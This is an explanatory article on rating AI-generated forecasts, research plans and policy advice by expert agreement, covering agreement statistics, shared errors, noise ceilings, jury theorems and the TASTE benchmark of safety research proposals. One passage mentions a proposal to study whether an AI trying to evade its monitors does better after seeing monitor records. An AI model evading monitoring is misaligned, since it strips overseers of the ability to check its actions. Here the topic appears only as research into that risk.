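# Rating AI strategic and policy advice by expert agreement or preference

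## Advice scored by opinion instead of results

Organisations now ask AI systems for advice as well as facts, and most of this advice takes one of three forms. A forecast gives the probability of a future event, such as an influenza pandemic within ten years. A research plan proposes what to study and how. A policy or strategic recommendation names a course of action for a government or company. Ideally, evaluators would judge the advice by what happened after someone followed it, or after the forecast came due. Often there is no such outcome to use, so they ask experts to rate the advice instead.

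The adviser is the AI system that gives the advice, and a rater is a person or model whose opinion of the advice serves as its score. An agreement score measures how closely the advice, or a judgment of advice, matches what experts chose or how they rated it. For example, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often AI models preferred the same safety research proposals as experienced researchers did.

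### A ministry with two plans

Suppose a health ministry asks an AI system which of two pandemic influenza plans to adopt. Under the large-stockpile plan, the ministry would buy enough antiviral drugs to treat a quarter of the population. Under the mixed plan, it would buy a smaller reserve for targeted use and spend the rest of the money on treating patients at home and preparing for temporary measures such as school closures. The AI system writes a two-page memo recommending the mixed plan, and a panel of nine public-health experts scores the memo.

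Real ministries face roughly this choice. Rich countries conventionally aim to stockpile enough antivirals for a quarter of their population. In *Transforming pandemic influenza antiviral stockpiling using a capacity-based approach*, Gavish and Huppert (2026) simulated how such a stockpile would perform in Britain, Japan and the United States. It kept hospital demand manageable in pandemics like those of 1957 and 1968. In a pandemic like that of 1918, the daily surge of patients exceeded hospital capacity by a factor of five to nine, even though the model gave the drugs to everyone with symptoms. Gavish and Huppert therefore suggest exploring a mix of measures. These results come from a simulation, and which plan is better still depends a good deal on what kind of pandemic arrives.

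### Why the outcome is missing

The ministry may wait decades for a pandemic, and the drugs will expire first. Even if one comes, the assessment can depend on when evaluators measure the results. The Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on pandemic preparedness, came out in October 2019, just before COVID-19. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the scores with death rates in the larger European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, better-prepared countries had more deaths per head (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 better-prepared countries had fewer deaths per head (a correlation of −0.55). An evaluator who used only the first months of data would have concluded that preparedness increased deaths.

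If the ministry adopts the large stockpile, nobody also gets to see how the mixed plan would have done in the same pandemic. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, and *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives everyday examples. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant would have offended on bail only if it grants bail. With loans, evaluators at least have thousands of cases and can compare stricter lenders with laxer ones, but a ministry's choice of plan gives them only one case.

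Expert opinion is an obvious substitute for missing outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, proposed using the consistency of experts' decisions to make up for some of the outcomes that those decisions had hidden. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) applies a similar idea to predictions of neurological recovery. Where treatment decisions left a patient's recovery unobserved, the researchers scored the prediction against experts' guesses of what would have happened, which they call imperfect. A panel's scores for a stockpiling memo are also imperfect, because its members are guessing at a result that nobody will observe.

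Results also depend on factors other than the advice. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026) found that almost £10 billion of the roughly £15 billion Britain spent on protective equipment was wasted. It blamed an inadequate stockpile, untested buying systems, poor data and heavy reliance on suppliers in one country, China. Under that system, even an excellent stockpiling plan could have looked terrible. Record-keeping also affects how results look. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a cross-country analysis, found no clear link between preparedness scores and reported death rates after 300 days. After the researchers corrected for incomplete counting and the age of each population, a score ten points higher was associated with a death rate about 10% lower, though the range of uncertainty just reached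 zero. Better-prepared countries had looked bad partly because they counted more of their deaths.

Even a clear outcome would be a flawed measure of the advice. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because the outcome also depends on luck. If the ministry buys the large stockpile, the purchase will look wise after a mild pandemic and foolish after a repeat of 1918, even though the reasoning behind it was the same. The best argument for asking experts at all is probably that they can judge the reasoning by what the ministry knew when it chose.

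These problems affect forecasts least. Many forecasts can be checked on a fixed date, and luck evens out over hundreds of them. But a forecast about 2050 doesn't help anyone choose an adviser this year, and a forecast of what would happen under a plan can never be checked if the ministry rejects the plan.

### Four ways to score the memo

The simplest method is to compare the adviser's choice with the experts' choices. Each of the nine experts studies the two plans without seeing the memo and picks one. If seven pick the large stockpile, that becomes the panel's answer, and the adviser, which recommended the mixed plan, scores zero on this question. One question is weak evidence, so evaluators ask a hundred and report the percentage of matches. They don't score the adviser's reasons, so an adviser that chose by coin toss would get full marks on any question where its choice happened to match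 the panel's.

Evaluators can instead show the panel two memos, from two AI systems or from an AI system and a civil servant, and ask each expert which is better. Each choice is recorded as a preference label, and a memo's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Experts can give credit for the reasoning without settling which plan is right. But a preference label is only relative, so a bad memo can win if the other is worse. In a variant, the AI system reads both memos and picks one, and its score is how often its pick matches the experts'. *TASTE* works this way, so it measures how well models judge proposals rather than how well they write them.

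In rubric grading, someone writes down the criteria beforehand and assigns points to each. A rubric for the stockpiling memo might give points for stating how severe a pandemic it assumes, allowing for the drugs expiring, checking hospital capacity, and considering a virus that antivirals do not stop. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) used a detailed rubric to rate arguments about philosophy and AI risk, where there is often no practical way to verify an answer. A rubric makes raters look at the same things, but it also confines them to those things, so a memo built around a decisive point that nobody had listed may earn nothing for it.

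A model judge is an AI model that grades memos in place of the expert panel. It receives the memo, usually with the rubric and sometimes with a few memos that experts have already graded. Cooper and colleagues also tried this, giving a model their rubric and three rated arguments and having it rate a fourth. Model judges are attractive because they cost less than a panel of professors and can grade ten thousand memos, which a panel will not do. Evaluators usually justify a model judge by showing that its grades resemble those of experts, so expert opinion is still, indirectly, the standard.

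Until recently, these methods were the exception in AI testing generally. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for language models) published between 2018 and 2024. About 81% relied at least partly on exact matches with a correct answer, 17% on model judges and 13% on human ratings. Exact matching needs a list of correct answers, and for a stockpiling question, the only one anyone can readily make is a list of what experts chose.

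### Three measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the number of matches divided by the number of cases. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate. Suppose the evaluators pose 100 questions, each offering a large stockpile or a mixed plan, and get these (invented) counts:

| | Adviser: large stockpile | Adviser: mixed plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel: large stockpile** | 68 | 12 | 80 |
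| **Panel: mixed plan** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The panel and the adviser agree on 68 + 8 = 76 of the 100 questions, or 76%. But each favours the large stockpile 80% of the time. If they answered at that rate without reading the questions, both would choose the large stockpile in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both would choose the mixed plan in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree 68% of the time by chance.

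Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. For the table, κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, which is much less impressive than 76%. An adviser that recommended the large stockpile every single time would match the panel on 80 questions out of 100, beating the adviser in the table, and its kappa would be exactly 0.

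Kappa depends on how often each option is chosen, as well as on how often the panel and the adviser agree. If they had each split their choices evenly between the plans, the same 76% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.52. Kappas from different sets of questions are therefore not directly comparable, and it helps to have the full table of choices.

When raters give marks instead of choices, evaluators usually report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together. Suppose experts give four memos 4, 5, 7 and 8 out of ten, and a model judge gives the same memos 6, 7, 9 and 10. The correlation is 1, even though the model judge marks every memo two points higher. The model judge's marks can be used to rank the memos, but not to decide which ones reach a pass mark of 6, because the model judge passes all four and the experts pass two.

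### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same advice agree. The ratings are reliable if the nine experts would give the memo much the same marks next month, or if nine other experts would. Validity is how closely the ratings track the quality they are meant to measure, which for the ministry is whether the plan would protect people. Bean and colleagues found that only 53% of the benchmarks in their review came with any evidence of validity.

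Low reliability limits validity because random error in the marks obscures any relation they have to the truth. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a personality test whose repeated results correlate at only 0.40. The test's correlation with anything else, even something measured perfectly, cannot be expected to exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. The same limit would apply to a panel whose marks were that unstable. Higher reliability raises the limit but does not make the ratings valid.

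Britain's pandemic planning before 2020 illustrates how experts can agree on advice that turns out badly. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief*, from July 2024, found that the government had prepared for influenza, that those preparations were inadequate for the pandemic that came, and that "groupthink" had often undermined the scientific advice. *UK Government ‘failed citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic* (Ireland, 2024) quotes the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, as saying that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Nobody asked a panel of those advisers to grade preparedness plans in, say, 2015, but if someone had, their marks would probably have agreed closely, and a plan built around influenza would probably have scored well.

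Planning for influenza was arguably sensible, and it was surely partly bad luck that a coronavirus came instead, but the inquiry also faulted problems that were visible at the time: an inflexible strategy dating from 2011, lessons from earlier exercises that officials had not fully learned, and advisers who lacked the freedom to express differing opinions. The last problem also affects agreement scores, because experts who have learned the same assumptions, or who hesitate to contradict one another, will give very consistent ratings whether or not the ratings are right.

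### What it takes to certify advice

The ministry's officials are not epidemiologists, so they want somebody to certify the memo. Certifying it means giving people who could not have written it good reason to trust it. Mathematics has a recent example of how that can work.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step, and was too long for anyone to read in a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that by the next day dozens of people had compiled the code, several separate checking programs had accepted the proof, and the communities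 had certified it as correct. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one program checked the whole exported proof, some 62 gigabytes, in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and another took just under 28 minutes.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means, but that task is small and well defined. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, includes a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean treats zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is a few lines long and belongs to Lean's standard mathematics library, and experts had already vetted it.

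People must also trust the checker. AI agents have become effective at finding flaws in Lean's kernel, the small program that does the checking (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Lean's developers responded by adding independent checkers, reasoning that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner's checker comes with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent.

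None of this requires anyone to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, and its 22 November draft still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. The machine checks that made the result certain had finished the day before, and the explanation for human readers is still incomplete.

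The stockpiling memo lacks nearly everything that made this possible. "The mixed plan is better" has no agreed formal statement, since it depends on how the ministry weighs money against deaths and a mild pandemic against a severe one. No set of rules determines whether "hospitals will cope if most patients stay at home" follows from the sentence before it. The experts can check the memo's sums and references more or less mechanically, but to judge the rest they have to think about pandemics themselves and see whether they reach the same conclusions. A Lean checker can confirm a proof that number theorists failed to find for a century and a half without any skill in number theory, but the panel's approval is only as reliable as its members' ability to tell a good stockpiling plan from a bad one.

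## What a high agreement score shows

Suppose the ministry's panel answers 100 questions about pandemic planning, each with two options, one of which is right. The evaluators don't know the right answers, so they can count how often the adviser agrees with the panel but not how often either is correct. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) points out that many benchmarks treat agreement as if it were accuracy. On two-option questions, the relation between agreement and accuracy is simple enough to work out in full.

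### Independent errors

With two options, the adviser and the panel agree when both are right and when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong option for them to pick. Call the adviser's accuracy *a* and the panel's accuracy *r*. If their errors are independent, meaning that the adviser is no more likely to fail on the questions the panel fails on, the probabilities multiply:

agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

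Collecting the terms in *a* gives

agreement = (1 − r) + (2r − 1)a

which is a straight line with slope 2r − 1. For a panel that is right 70% of the time the slope is 0.4, so ten more points of accuracy earn an adviser four more points of agreement. An adviser that is right 70% of the time matches the panel on 58% of questions, one that is right 90% of the time on 66%, and a perfect one on 70%. The slope is positive whenever *r* is above 0.5. A panel that merely beats chance will therefore rank advisers in the right order, even if every adviser is better than the panel.

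Agreement scores can reliably separate a better adviser from a worse one only with enough questions. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time and another 70%. If the panel is right 70% of the time, separating their scores by two standard errors takes about 300 questions. If the panel is right 55% of the time, the gap between the advisers' scores shrinks to two percentage points, and separating them takes about 5,000 questions.

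The scores can also understate how good an adviser is, since one that is right nine times in ten can score only 66%. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), which tested nine models on six real datasets, concludes that when expert answers vary a lot, scores can be deceptively low for both human experts and AI models.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a new diagnostic against an older, imperfect one. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives an example with 100 cases that are actually positive and 900 that are actually negative. The older test is right 90% of the time on each group, so it labels 90 of the actual positives and 90 of the actual negatives as positive. The new test detects 80% of the actual positives, but it flags only 90 of the 180 cases that the older test labeled positive, so its detection rate appears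 to be 50% when the older test is the standard.

If the errors are independent and the older test's accuracy is known, simple formulas can recover the new test's true accuracy. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares three of them. For the panel, we can do the same by solving the line for *a*. If agreement is 66% and the panel is right 70% of the time, *a* = (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.90. But nobody knows the panel's accuracy, because the outcomes needed to measure it are missing.

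### Shared errors

Independence is a strong assumption. The adviser learned much of what it knows from literature that the experts also read, and some of that literature is wrong. Shared errors are mistakes that the adviser and the rater make on the same cases, and they raise agreement without raising accuracy. Here are three invented advisers, scored against a panel that gets 70 of 100 questions right:

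| | Right, of the 70 the panel gets right | Right, of the 30 the panel gets wrong | Total correct | Agreement with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adviser A** | 70 | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| **Adviser B** | 68 | 22 | 90 | 76 |
| **Adviser C** | 66 | 4 | 70 | 92 |

Adviser A copies the panel, so it agrees with the panel on every question. Adviser B agrees with the panel on 76 questions (68 that both get right and 8 that both get wrong). Adviser C agrees on 92 (66 that both get right and 26 that both get wrong). B ranks last by agreement, although it answers 20 more questions correctly than either A or C.

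The formula needs one more term to cover this:

agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r) + 2c

where *c* is the amount by which the share of questions both get right exceeds *ar*. For adviser C that is 0.66 − 0.49 = 0.17. With independent errors C would have scored 58, and the other 34 points come entirely from failing where the panel fails.

A very high agreement score limits how good an adviser can be. Adviser C differs from the panel on eight questions, so it could have between 62 and 78 correct answers. Adviser B differs on 24, so it could have between 46 and 94. An agreement score close to 100 shows that the adviser is about as accurate as the panel, but not how accurate the panel is.

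Correlated errors can also make a medical test look much more accurate than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which a new test detects 80% of infections and the test it is compared against detects half. If the two tests' errors are independent, the comparison gives the correct figure of 80%. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, the new test appears to detect 96%.

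Comparisons between advisers probably often hold up even when the expert panel is flawed, because the same panel rates every adviser. In simulations, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect reference did fairly little harm to the estimated difference between two tests, except when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. That exception could easily apply when an adviser trained to imitate experts is compared with one that relies on its own simulations.

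Shared evidence alone can lead the panel and the adviser to the same error. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* discusses software that looks for disease at the root of a tooth. If dentists label the same X-ray that the software reads, agreement between them can show that the software finds what experts see in the image, but not that the tooth is diseased, because neither can see what the X-ray misses. Likewise, if the panel and the adviser both rely on a briefing that overstates how well antivirals work, they may agree on the large stockpile for the same bad reason.

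Xu and colleagues prove that an adviser's accuracy is at least as high as its agreement score if, on the questions the panel gets wrong, the adviser gives the right answer more often than it repeats the panel's mistake. Adviser B meets this condition (22 against 8) and its accuracy is above its score, while Adviser C fails it (4 against 26) and its accuracy is well below its score. The condition is reasonable for an adviser that reasons separately from the experts, but evaluators without outcome data can't check it because they don't know which questions the panel got wrong.

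### Where the experts do worse than chance

A panel that is right 70% of the time overall can still be wrong most of the time on some kinds of question. Suppose it gets 64 of 80 ordinary questions right but only 6 of the 20 that depend on a mistaken assumption, such as that the next pandemic will be influenza. On those 20, *r* is 0.3 and the slope is −0.4, so more accurate advisers agree with the panel less often. A perfect adviser would match the panel on 30% of them, and one that was always wrong would match it on 70%.

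This can reverse the overall ranking too. Suppose two advisers both get 80% of the ordinary questions right, but the first gets 80% of the misleading questions right and the second gets only 40%. Even if their errors are independent of the panel's within each group, the first would have 80 correct answers and be expected to agree with the panel on 62, while the second would have 72 correct answers and be expected to agree on about 65.

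*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of a similar problem in software testing, where a model judge may agree with experts on routine passes but let most subtle defects through, so its overall agreement stays high even though it fails at its job. Reporting agreement separately for different kinds of question helps if evaluators can guess which kinds are risky. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* recommends splitting results by how strongly the experts agreed. This is sensible where the problem is random disagreement, but it won't expose a mistake that nearly all the experts make.

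Adding options changes the arithmetic, because two wrong answers no longer have to match. With *k* options, and with independent errors that scatter evenly over the wrong ones,

agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r) / (k − 1)

The slope is now positive whenever *r* is above 1/k. Experts choosing among five plans could be right 40% of the time and still rank advisers correctly. But wrong answers often don't scatter. If every wrong answer is the conventional plan, the question effectively has two options, and a panel that is right 40% of the time ranks advisers backwards. Xu and colleagues' floor holds for any number of options, under the same condition.

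### The noise ceiling

When experts give marks instead of choices, the square-root limit that reliability sets on correlations applies even to a perfect judge. To see why, think of each mark as a stable part, *T*, plus a random error, *E*, from things like tiredness or a hurried reading. Reliability is then the share of the variation in the marks that comes from *T*. A perfect judge would report *T* exactly, and its correlation with the experts' marks would be

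cov(T, T + E) / (σ_T σ_marks) = σ_T² / (σ_T σ_marks) = σ_T / σ_marks = √reliability

where σ is the standard deviation and the errors are unrelated to *T*. This is the noise ceiling, the highest agreement score a perfect judge could expect. If the reliability is 0.72, the ceiling is √0.72, or about 0.85, and a judge that scores 0.80 has little room left to improve. *SCRIBE* (2026), a project on representing meaning, reports reliabilities from 0.72 to 0.84 for people's ratings, which put the ceiling between 0.85 and 0.92. For the same reason, Cooper and colleagues expect the best possible ratings to score only about 85 out of 100 on their set of arguments.

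The idea is familiar from brain imaging. A scanner records a somewhat different response each time a person sees the same picture, and no model of the brain can predict that variation, which puts a ceiling on how well a model can perform. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) compares ways of estimating the ceiling. One method splits the repeated measurements into two halves and correlates them, then adjusts the correlation ρ upwards to 2ρ / (1 + ρ) because each half contains only half the data. If the average marks from two halves of a panel correlated at 0.56, the reliability of the full panel would be about 0.72.

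Larger panels have higher ceilings because random errors cancel in the average. If nine experts' marks correlate at 0.22 with one another, the average of their marks has a reliability of 0.72. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which collected ratings of how safe streets look, estimates a ceiling of 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. A score of 0.70 could not be expected with one rating per image but would be unremarkable with twenty, so an agreement score means little to a reader who doesn't know the ceiling.

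Matching a single human rater is much easier than reaching the ceiling. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) examined spoken-language tests in which the average fluency mark from 80 trained raters was so reliable that the ceiling was 0.99. A single rater's marks correlated with that average at only about 0.6. A model that scored 0.75 would therefore beat a typical rater but still be far from the ceiling.

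A model can agree with experts more than they agree with each other without being wiser than they are. If two experts' marks correlate at 0.5, a judge with no random error can be expected to correlate with each of them at √0.5, or 0.71. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) reports an average kappa between a model judge and an expert of 0.59 for one model and 0.55 for another, against 0.48 between two experts. The paper says this shows alignment with a noisy panel but not superiority to it. In small samples, chance can also push a model's score above the estimated ceiling, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) notes.

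The "perfect judge" is perfect only at predicting expert opinion. *T* is the average mark that infinitely many similar experts would give, so it includes every mistake they share. A judge that reaches the ceiling has learned what the profession thinks, and an adviser that knew the truth might score lower where the profession is wrong.

An adviser that only imitates experts can still be somewhat better than they are, because imitation can remove random error from their judgments. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe Lewis Goldberg's experiment, in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments and applied it to new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, which Kahneman and Klein attribute to inconsistency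 in the clinicians' judgments.

### When experts agree with one another

The usual argument for trusting a panel goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that each rater has the same chance, above one half, of being right on a yes-or-no question, and that their errors are independent. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any one rater, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the panel grows. For 11 raters who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least six are right is

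Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 11 raters independently choose between two answers and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such raters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each of the 11 is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, and adding raters makes it less accurate.

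A majority is more accurate than a single rater only if raters make different mistakes. If all 11 make the same ones, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as each rater, and a majority of 11,000 would do no better. Asking experts to answer separately is not enough to prevent shared mistakes, because people who never influence each other can still be wrong together if they share evidence, concepts or methods (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

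Suppose the available evidence is sound on 80% of questions and misleading on the other 20%. Each expert is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 20% of the time when it is misleading, for an average of 60%. The majority of eleven such experts is right about 74% of the time, nearly as good as Condorcet's figure. But the majority of a thousand would be right only about 80% of the time, because it would almost always be wrong on the misleading questions. The consensus is also stronger when it is wrong, since about 80% of experts choose the wrong answer when the evidence is misleading, while about 70% choose the right answer when it is sound. Real questions may not follow this pattern, but a strong consensus doesn't rule it out. Panels of AI models have the same problem, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more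 alike as the models become more capable.

Disagreement is easier to interpret, because two experts who give different answers to a yes-or-no question can't both be right. A panel that often disagrees therefore can't be very accurate. Xu and colleagues show that the experts' average accuracy is at most about the square root of their average pairwise agreement, as long as one expert being right never makes another less likely to be right. If pairs of experts agree on 64% of questions, their average accuracy is at most about 80% (a little more for a small panel). Higher agreement raises this limit but doesn't show that the experts reach it.

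All of this assumes that there is a right answer for the majority to find. Experts who weigh money against deaths differently may prefer different plans even if none of them is mistaken about pandemics.

### Which experts have earned trust

Psychologists have tried to find out whether a panel beats chance in many professions. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied people with impressive intuition, such as firefighting commanders. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* together, but they mostly agreed.

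Kahneman and Klein conclude that expert intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict outcomes, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid and clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can detect life-threatening infections before blood tests come back positive, even though they struggle at first to explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because any public information that reliably predicted a share price would already have changed it.

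People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

Confidence is a poor guide to an expert's skill, because faulty intuitions feel much like good ones. Reputation may not be reliable either. Kahneman and Klein note that researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, which works if the colleagues have seen who gets results. They also argue that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud.

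An epidemiologist on the ministry's panel probably has this kind of mixed expertise. Influenza returns every winter, so forecasts of hospital demand a few weeks ahead get regular feedback, but choices between national stockpiling strategies get almost none. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and the panel can also do calculations and argue about them. But where the calculations don't settle a question, the experts have to rely on judgments that experience has rarely corrected.

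The best-known test of such judgments is Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, published in 2005 and reissued as *Expert Political Judgment* (2017). Over almost 20 years, Tetlock asked experts for forecasts and compared them with what happened. Each question had three possible outcomes, according to Collins in *Expert Political Judgment*, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Experts divided ten points among the outcomes based on how likely they thought each was. A review of Tetlock's later book, *Superforecasting*, counts 284 experts and 82,361 predictions. Life Itself's *notes on tetlock and gardners superforecasting* gives about 28,000 predictions, presumably because it counts each three-way question once.

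About 15% of the events that the experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of those they called certain did not. Tetlock compared the average expert's accuracy to roughly that of a chimpanzee throwing darts. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the task, which they think is impossible because history is too complex. If a panel's accuracy on such questions is near chance, the slope of the agreement line is near zero, and an adviser's score shows almost nothing about the adviser's accuracy.

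Later accounts, including Tetlock's own, are less bleak. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) notes that a small group of the experts did a little better than chance. Tetlock called them foxes, people who draw on many ideas, and contrasted them with hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins draws the lesson that experts were bad, others were worse and simple algorithms were better. In *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that using his book to justify ignoring experts on Brexit was a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

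In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock describes the main finding as serious overconfidence. He says his later forecasting research, sponsored by the US intelligence community, put the earlier results in a new light by suggesting that organisations can find and train good forecasters. The tournaments in that research mostly asked about the coming year or so, and skill at such forecasts may not carry over to planning for a pandemic decades away. But a ministry could choose its panel partly by members' forecasting records, which would give it some evidence that they beat chance before it used their opinions to score advice.

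## Research proposals and arguments rated by researchers

A ministry might choose its experts partly by their forecasting records, but many fields have none. No one has tracked which AI safety researchers were right about which projects would matter, and many of the projects concern AI systems that don't exist yet. *TASTE* therefore treats researchers' preferences between safety research proposals as the correct answers. Baig and colleagues report how much the researchers agreed at each stage of building the test, including stages where they barely agreed, so readers can see where the final figure comes from.

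### Writing and rating the proposals

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for a four-month research fellowship. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked backwards from each proposal to questions that might have prompted it. The final set of 45 questions also included some that Baig and colleagues wrote themselves. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automated selection cut these to three per question, or 135 in total. One proposal was to test whether an AI system trying to evade its monitors does better after seeing records of the monitors at work than after reading only their specification.

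One round of selection favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones. Baig and colleagues say this improved quality, in their own judgment, but reduced novelty. The researchers rating the proposals therefore probably saw few very unusual ones, and *TASTE* can't show how they would have rated such proposals.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals. They came from MATS (a research fellowship) and Constellation (a research centre). Four of them rated each set of three proposals. Each rater gave every proposal in the set an overall score from 1 (typical of an AI model) to 5 (typical of a full-time safety researcher), and marked their confidence in that set of ratings as weak, medium or strong.

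The four researchers first worked alone, with 90 minutes to score 15 proposals. They then split into two pairs, and each pair spent an hour discussing its disagreements before revising its scores. Across both stages, each researcher had about ten minutes per proposal, which isn't long to assess a plan for four months' work.

### Agreement before and after discussion

To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been part of the same discussion. They left out ties, so researchers who chose at random would agree 50% of the time. For proposals written for the same question, the results were:

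| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | 56% | 46% |
| **Medium** | 49% | 42% |
| **Strong** | 59% | 68% |
| **Any** | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise in agreement from 53% for all preferences before discussion to 68% for strongly confident preferences after it. Across all confidence levels, however, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion, a change small enough to be due to chance.

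Discussion may have helped where researchers were strongly confident, but the evidence is weak. The 59% comes from 70 comparisons and the 68% from 58. If the comparisons were independent, the standard error would be about six percentage points for each figure and about eight or nine for the nine-point difference between them. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons. That researcher's agreement with the other pair was 59% for all preferences before discussion and 62% for strongly confident ones after it. The larger gains came from six researchers who supplied two to eight comparisons each.

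Baig and colleagues also tried averaging the two partners' original scores instead of letting them talk. Agreement was 57%, no better than before. They take this as a sign that discussion adds information that the separate scores lack. Discussion may have changed the researchers' confidence more than their preferences. A researcher who hears a serious objection might still prefer the same proposal but feel less sure about it, so the judgments still labeled "strong" would be the safer ones. The table fits this explanation, since agreement rose among the strongly confident preferences and fell among the rest, though most of these changes could be due to chance.

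### Correcting mistakes or spreading a view

Whether discussion makes ratings better depends on why the researchers disagreed in the first place. Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and had a model, Claude Fable 5, summarise and classify 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise | 23% |
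| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing text, unfamiliarity with earlier work and doubts about the question account for 37% of the disagreements, and a short conversation can clear them up. When a researcher revises a score because a colleague pointed out a sentence they had misread, the new score is almost certainly better.

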